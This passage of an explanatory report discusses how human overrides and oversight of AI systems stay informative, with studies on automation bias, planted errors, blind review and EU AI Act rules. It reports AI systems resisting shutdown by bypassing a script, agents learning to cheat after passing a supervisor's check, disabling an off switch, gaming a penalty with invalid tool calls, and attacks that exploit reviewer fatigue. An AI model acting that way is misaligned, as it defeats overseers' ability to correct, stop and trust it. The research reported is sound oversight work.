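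The study compared four methods: Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and evolution strategies. Empirical Sarsa learns from the next action carried out, even if it was the operator's, while virtual Sarsa uses the action the system would have chosen. Evolution strategies try many variants of a system and favour those with the highest total reward.

In the first test, the system chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and it could do the task honestly or cheat in either setting.

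| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work in the simulation | 0 |
| Cheating in the simulation | 1 |
| Honest work in reality | 2 |
| Cheating in reality | 3 |
| Stopped by the supervisor | −3 |

If the system chose reality, a supervisor first checked how it would behave in the simulation, and stopped the real task if it would cheat there. In the second test, the system could disable an off switch. In the third, it could drink whisky for a small bonus, but many of its actions would then be random.

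| Method | Task with a supervisor | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, would cheat in both, gets stopped | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, would cheat in both, gets stopped | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Would be honest in the simulation, cheats in reality | Yes | No |

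On the supervised task, each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. The system trained with evolution strategies earned the most reward, but its behaviour was the most worrying because it passed the supervisor's check and then cheated. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because the supervisor can see that something is wrong.

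The whisky test shows a drawback of ignoring interventions. Drinking the whisky makes the system's later actions random. Q-learning treats these random actions as outside changes to the system's choices and ignores them, so the system drinks. Designers can avoid this if they can define the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the off switch as a modification of the system's actions.

Q-learning is also a poor example of learning from overrides, because the system keeps trying to cheat no matter how often the supervisor stops it. A developer usually wants a system to learn what an override reveals about the task without learning to prevent the next one. Whether that happens depends partly on how the override is recorded in the training data. If the clerk's £1,400 becomes the correct label for a claim, and the software is trained only to predict labels, training doesn't reward it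 for avoiding her. If each override instead counts as a penalty, as in some of the robotics methods described earlier, the software is trained partly to avoid her.

Yielding to an operator can also leave a system less able to continue afterwards. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that use a memory of recent events to avoid other aircraft. While someone else flies a drone, its memory keeps updating on that person's manoeuvres rather than its own. The drones were more likely to collide after they regained control. The best of three redesigned memories cut these collisions by 74 per cent without making uninterrupted flights worse. Until developers fix such problems, operators may reasonably hesitate to override a system that is performing adequately.

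### Language models

These results don't transfer directly to language models. Developers train chatbots and coding agents on examples of following instructions and on people's preferences. The models don't explicitly calculate the value of waiting, and nothing in their training requires them to become less obedient as they learn more about users. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, including ways around a check. Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because they let it escape a penalty for failing. If overrides lowered an agent's score, it could learn to avoid them in the same way.

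In shutdown tests, some models' compliance depended heavily on their instructions. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

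Much of the resistance to shutdown may have been confusion about which instruction mattered more. Thorstad, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply, which was to request the next problem. It also disappeared when the models were given the reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them.

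Thorstad adds that the study used a single harmless task and that most of the resistance came from one model. But operators don't always phrase an order perfectly, and a system that stops only after a careful explanation is less safe than one that stops at once. Newer models have since replaced the three that resisted. Neither study tested a model before and after further training, so they can't show whether learning from users makes models more or less likely to stop.

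Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed models through training, but they measured yielding to a user's disagreement rather than to an operator's override. They tested 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, from 30 models. Each test described an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers inserted a verdict on the action as though the model had already given it, and then had the user disagree. They measured how much more likely the model was to abandon the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

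Most of the models already yielded to disagreement before post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of training, and by 59 points soon after instructions entered the training data. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until it was trained on example conversations, when the effect rose from 10 to 27 points. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from the first checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over the next 52.

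Post-training then changed the figure by a median of 11 points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. Two assistants built from the same OLMo-3 base moved in opposite directions. This is evidence against any general rule that training on human feedback makes models steadily more yielding or steadily less so.

Post-training had a more consistent effect on *which* questions a model yielded on. For the assistant Tülu-3 8B, using an earlier checkpoint from its own preference training to predict where the finished version would yield removed 85 per cent of the error that remained after accounting for how the model answered without pressure. Using a different assistant built from the same base removed only 19 per cent. Two assistants can therefore yield equally often overall but on different questions, so an insurer that switched to another assistant built on the same base would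 need to test again.

Changing a verdict under pressure is also different from obeying an order. The clerk wants the software to halt a payment when she says so, but she doesn't want it to stop reporting rust because she sounds annoyed. Training that makes a model hold to a correct finding could look like a loss of deference, even if the model still carries out every order. A developer would have to measure how often the model obeys orders separately from how often it changes its findings under pressure.

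A system can also defer by asking before it acts. The theory predicts that a system will ask fewer questions as it learns. This happened in the robot-gated training method described earlier, where the robot asked for help less often as its actions came to match the human's. Composer instead came to ask more questions, because asking carried no penalty.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant to ask about unclear requests and tested it with people. Its results came closer to what people intended, it asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and people hedged and guessed less in their answers. It also used about half as much text per round on average, mostly because it needed less internal reasoning. Training can therefore make a system's questions more useful, whether or not it changes how many the system asks. For a clerk with two hundred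 claims to review, a few well-chosen questions could be more useful than a system that stops at every payment.

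## How can overrides be kept independent and informative?

An insurer can test whether its clerks still catch errors, have them reach their own answer before they see the software's, change which decisions enter the training data, or send the clerks fewer claims. The evidence for these measures is uneven. Airports have tested their staff with planted threats for years, while most proposals for protecting training data rest on simulations or on argument alone.

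### Planting known errors

Deliberately planting errors measures the share that operators catch, which can't be calculated from an override log. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a forbidden item and immediately learns whether it was planted. Airports typically do this with 1 to 4 per cent of bags. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

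Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Some items are much harder to spot than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. The researchers measured its reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Reliability reached 0.7 after about 100 planted items per screener, as long as the items were not so easy that screeners caught more than 90 per cent of them. The standard formula for a longer test is

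new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the present reliability and the new test is k times as long. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but would ideally want more than 0.9 before a score has consequences for an individual. By the formula, that takes about 390 planted items. The airport planted an item in 2.9 per cent of bags, and at that rate a claims clerk would have to review about 13,000 claims to meet 390 planted errors. An insurer could therefore measure its clerks as a group long before it could fairly judge any one of them.

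The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted errors measure more than skill at spotting planted errors. (An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate link in one set of data and none in another.)

Realistic planted errors are hard to make. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 24 per cent of planted images had visible artefacts and 26 per cent showed unrealistic scenarios. If clerks can recognise planted errors because they look odd, their detection rate will overstate how well they catch real ones. The insurer also has to remove each planted error before anyone pays it or trains on it.

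Planting errors may improve checking as well as measure it, because errors become less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes such a benefit in laboratory searches for rare targets.

Airport screeners know about the planted images, but Duolingo planted fake cases without telling the proctors who review its at-home English test. A model uses typing rhythm to flag test takers who seem to be copying a text instead of composing one. A trained proctor then watches the recording and accepts or rejects the flag. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fake flags to 170 past tests that had raised no suspicion and mixed them into the proctors' normal work. The test takers already had their results, so the experiment could not harm them. Proctors rejected only 50 per cent of the fake flags.

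Duolingo then revised its guidelines. Irregular typing no longer counted as evidence, which is sensible because it was the reason the model had raised the flag. Proctors could now uphold a flag only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. When Belzak and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 170 tests, proctors rejected 71 per cent of the fake flags. They also rejected 13 per cent of the flags that the model had actually raised, up from 9 per cent, and nobody knows how many of those people had cheated. The two experiments took place months apart and used different tests, so the guidelines may not explain the whole improvement, but rewriting them cost very little.

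The fake flags also revealed a bias that an overall rejection rate would have hidden.

| Nationality of test taker | Fake flags rejected, old guidelines | Fake flags rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian or French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Each group contained only 15 to 30 test takers, so these figures are rough. But if proctors treated the model's real false alarms the same way, a model trained on their decisions could learn that typing habits common among Chinese test takers are signs of cheating.

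Simpler measures of vigilance are less informative. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Many did check the work, but their checks were too general to expose the defect, or they misread the evidence when they found it. An insurer that recorded whether its clerks felt sure, or whether they opened the photographs, could likewise overlook poor checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times drop and whether people stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better.

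### A second reviewer who works blind

Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. A second reviewer can find others if she sees neither the software's figure nor the first clerk's decision. If she sees the software's figure, she may well repeat the first clerk's mistake. Similarly, ten clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study accepted the same wrong term for a cough.

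Two independent reviewers also make it possible to estimate how many errors both of them missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals they can't all catch. If one reviewer finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of these are the same errors, the estimated total is

a × b / c.

For example, if the clerk finds 40 errors, the second reviewer finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimate is 50.

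The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to catch. In the second round of the earlier retraining example, the software made 80 obvious errors and 160 subtle ones, and the clerks caught 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. Two reviewers with the same catch rates would each find 104 errors, and about 71 of these would be found by both. The formula gives 152, but the true number is 240, so the result is best treated as a minimum. Blind review also doubles the work on every claim in the sample, and somebody has to settle the disagreements.

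### Answering before seeing the system's answer

The software can also hide its figure until the clerk has entered her own. This leaves her nothing to anchor on for that claim, and the log gains an answer given before she saw the software's figure. The insurer can then measure how far she moves towards the software:

(final answer − own answer) / (software's answer − own answer).

The clerk would have paid £1,050, but she settled on £1,500 after seeing the software's figure of £1,800. She moved £450 out of a possible £750, so she gave the software's figure a weight of 0.6. A high weight is sensible when the software is right. If her weight on claims the software gets wrong rises from year to year, she is becoming more deferential, even if she overrides as often as before.

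Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. They called the designs cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before relying on advice. One design had people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An employer who chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore choose the one that does least to reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions.

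Operators who answer before seeing the AI's answer can still be influenced by it over time. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and their answers still drifted towards the network's bias. A clerk in a hurry can also type in any figure just to see the software's.

The main drawback of having people work out their own answers is the time it takes. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to settle a claim alone and three to review the software's proposal. If she had to work out her own figure on every claim, the software would save her no time. Doing so on one claim in ten would take about 23 per cent longer than only reviewing proposals, and if the software chose those claims at random, they would still show how her judgement was changing.

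### Rotating reviewers

Rotating reviewers addresses fatigue. EU rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how their performance changes over that time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of screeners under a high workload. The share of forbidden items they detected dropped by 2 per cent after ten minutes, then fell at an increasing rate. This supports short shifts for fast, repetitive work, but it is a poor guide to how long a clerk can usefully review claims that take several minutes each.

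Short breaks do not help with skills that fade over months. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The colonoscopy studies give some reason to doubt that this would work, because the Polish doctors did worse even on days without the software, while the Norwegian doctors, who had stopped using it completely, showed no such loss. People may therefore need longer periods without the system, though the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this. Longer periods cost more, since the insurer has to pay for work that the software could have sped up.

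### Withholding the system's output

A more thorough measure is to withhold the software's figure on a random share of claims. The clerk settles these on her own, so her decisions provide test cases and training labels that the software's current proposals have not influenced. Random selection matters because if she chose which claims to settle alone, she might choose the easy ones.

Having clerks settle even a small share of claims unaided limits how far a feedback loop can drift. By Taori and Hashimoto's formula, if clerks settled 5 per cent of claims unaided and accepted the software's decision on the rest without checking, a skew could grow to at most 20 times what one round of training adds. The limit applies only if the clerks haven't picked up the software's mistakes in their own unaided judgement.

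In medicine, withholding a model's output may harm patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe the practice as a randomised trial that never ends. It gives accurate measurements, but once doctors rely on a model and its use is the standard of care, patients without its alerts may be at greater risk or get less than their fair share of attention. The objection is weaker for motor claims, where the customer might only wait a little longer for a settlement.

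Ansari and colleagues propose a way to measure a model's performance without withholding anything. Their method addresses a problem that CHARTwatch's developers faced, in which successful treatment makes correct alerts look false. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would deteriorate without the model. The model raises 200 alerts, which cover 70 of these patients, and doctors prevent 35 of the 70 deteriorations. The records then contain only 65 deteriorations, 35 of them with an alert, so the model appears to have predicted 54 per cent of deteriorations when it predicted 70 per cent.

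The method estimates how many deteriorations the model prevented, using data on how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors gave it once they had the model. The corrected share is

1 − (deteriorations without an alert) / (recorded deteriorations + prevented deteriorations),

which here is 1 − 30 / (65 + 35), or 70 per cent. The formula assumes that the model affects patients only through its alerts, so that the 30 patients without an alert are the same as they would have been anyway.

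In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. Without the correction, the estimated share of deteriorations that the model predicted was off by about 40 per cent when the model had raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. In a real hospital, the correction's accuracy would depend on the estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can fully test whether that estimate has left out something important. The method also corrects only the total. The hospital would know that about 35 patients had avoided deterioration because of an alert, but not which ones, so it couldn't correct their labels before retraining.

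### Recording where each label came from

If an insurer can't keep every label independent, it can at least record which ones are. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do something similar by recording, for each piece of AI-produced research work, whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was, how much AI helped with the review, and when any defects were found. It rates the feasibility of this as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write different parts of the same output.

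A claims office could apply the idea to its settlements as follows.

| How the clerk reached the figure | How the developer could use it |
|---|---|
| Settled the claim without seeing the software's figure | For training and testing |
| Entered her own figure, then saw the software's | For training and testing, using her first figure |
| Changed the software's figure | For training, but not for testing the software |
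| Accepted the figure after opening the evidence | With less weight, until somebody checks a sample |
| Accepted the figure without opening the evidence | As a claim with no label |

The form on the clerk's screen also affects what the label means. ZenML's *Designing Human-AI Interaction for Critical Decision-Making in High-Stakes Testing* (2026), a summary of a talk by a Duolingo engineer, describes a model that detects headphones during an exam. Proctors originally had to say only whether to record a violation. If the model had detected a hearing aid, a proctor would rightly answer no, but that answer would teach the model that it had seen nothing resembling headphones. Asking separately whether the model detected the object correctly and whether the object broke the rules gives a usable answer to both questions.

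Treating unchecked acceptances as unlabelled keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but it also removes most of the correct ones. In the first round of the retraining example, clerks accepted the software's figure on 9,150 of 10,000 claims, and all but 240 of those figures were correct. Software trained only on the other 850 claims would have few ordinary ones to learn from. To avoid this, the insurer could have an experienced adjuster settle a random one in 20 of the accepted claims without seeing the software's figure, then count each of those claims 20 times in training. This would add about 460 settlements. Dropping every case that the software may have influenced, much as Adam and colleagues dropped the patients their model had flagged, takes less work but loses more information.

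Labels that record their origin would be more useful if models used that information. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when one observation comes back to a model several times. Suppose a car's damage is equally likely to be old or new, and an engineer who is right three times out of four reports that it is old. The model should now be 75 per cent sure that the damage is old. If a clerk then quotes the engineer and a summary quotes the clerk, a model that treats these as three independent reports of the same quality would be 96 per cent sure.

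The researchers trained two small language models on invented sets of reports, each labelled as a new observation or a repeat of an earlier one. Their new training method penalised a model for changing its answer after a repeat, and for changing it by the wrong amount after a new observation. After eight repetitions, models with ordinary training had shifted by about as much as going from 50 to 74 per cent sure, compared with 50 to about 53 per cent for models trained with the new method. The latter still responded to new evidence, and their errors in doing so fell by 41 to 44 per cent.

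Huang and colleagues also simulated a loop in which a more confident model led people to repeat its claims more often, and the new method reduced drift there too. But the people were simulated, and every report came with an accurate account of its source, which the clerk's log usually lacks. The method also addresses how a model weighs the reports it reads, so an insurer would still need to deal separately with contaminated labels in its training data.

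### Asking less often

All these measures take up the operator's time, which may already be the scarcest resource in the process. The alternative is to send her fewer cases and hope she checks them better.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that sending every action to a person can be less safe than letting some through automatically. In the paper's simulation, a guard program scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. She judges perfectly up to a certain number of reviews. After that, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent.

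| Reviews before she tires | Share sent to her at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest settings still send her most of the actions, partly because Turan filled the set with hard cases, about two-thirds of which needed approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where most commands are harmless, the best share to send her could be much lower.

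An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the guard sends 88 per cent of the harmless actions to a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews, she approves the malicious one 40 per cent of the time. If the guard sends only 26 per cent, she is still alert when the malicious action reaches her and blocks it.

As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from assuming that people tire in this way, and no human reviewers took part. The simulation also leaves out breaks and any effect of practice. It still describes a real trade-off, but a shorter queue would not have fixed most of the problem in Anthropic's permission experiment, because testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

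Coding tools are already moving in this direction. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a Cursor feature that limits how often users must review an agent's commands. Many commands run without review because they are on an approved list or can't affect anything outside a sealed-off environment. A small AI model checks the rest, and can open files to see what a command would do. If it blocks an action, the coding agent receives the reason and often finds a safer way to proceed without involving the user.

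The reviewing model in Cursor's Auto-review blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had around 40 per cent of actions blocked. Cursor tested the model on 6,122 examples from its own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases, since real ones were too rare. Gomes and McPeak report how often Auto-review interrupts people but not what share of dangerous actions it catches, so the low interruption rate could mean either that the model is accurate or that it is too permissive.

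The case for automated review is strong where the alternative is a person clicking through prompts, who adds little safety and whose approvals are bad training data. The objection is that people who review less get less practice and produce fewer corrections. Those corrections also come only from cases the automated reviewer flagged as uncertain, so its high-confidence mistakes never reach a person.

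Researchers at Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, calculate from AI companies' own figures that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do inside those companies (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these records, and people then read about 50. The researchers suggest planting flaws to test whether the remaining review works.

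A company can reduce these losses by also sending people a random sample of the actions that the automated reviewer allowed. Sampling alone is slow when dangerous actions are rare. If one allowed action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who checks 100 a day will see a dangerous one about every ten days. The company can plant errors to give her more practice and measure how often she catches them, while the random sample shows which mistakes the automated reviewer actually makes.

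### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these precautions for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since most participants in Vicente and Matute's later experiment noticed that the AI made errors and still copied them. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and does not mention seeded errors.

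The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where requiring two confirmations would be disproportionate. The two people need not judge without seeing the system's proposed match, since their task is to confirm it.

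The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* text addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence the system's later input data, and they must take measures against any loops that remain. This seems to cover a clerk's unchecked acceptance of a wrong figure. It is less clear whether it covers a correct alert that leads to successful treatment, because the alert was not biased. The paragraph also doesn't specify whether a system that its developer retrains once a year "continues to learn".

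Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III includes pricing for life and health insurance but not the settlement of motor claims, so the claims office would probably fall outside these rules.

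Systems already in use before those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether an older system that learns from its operators has to comply may therefore depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change, and the regulation's rule on older systems does not settle that.
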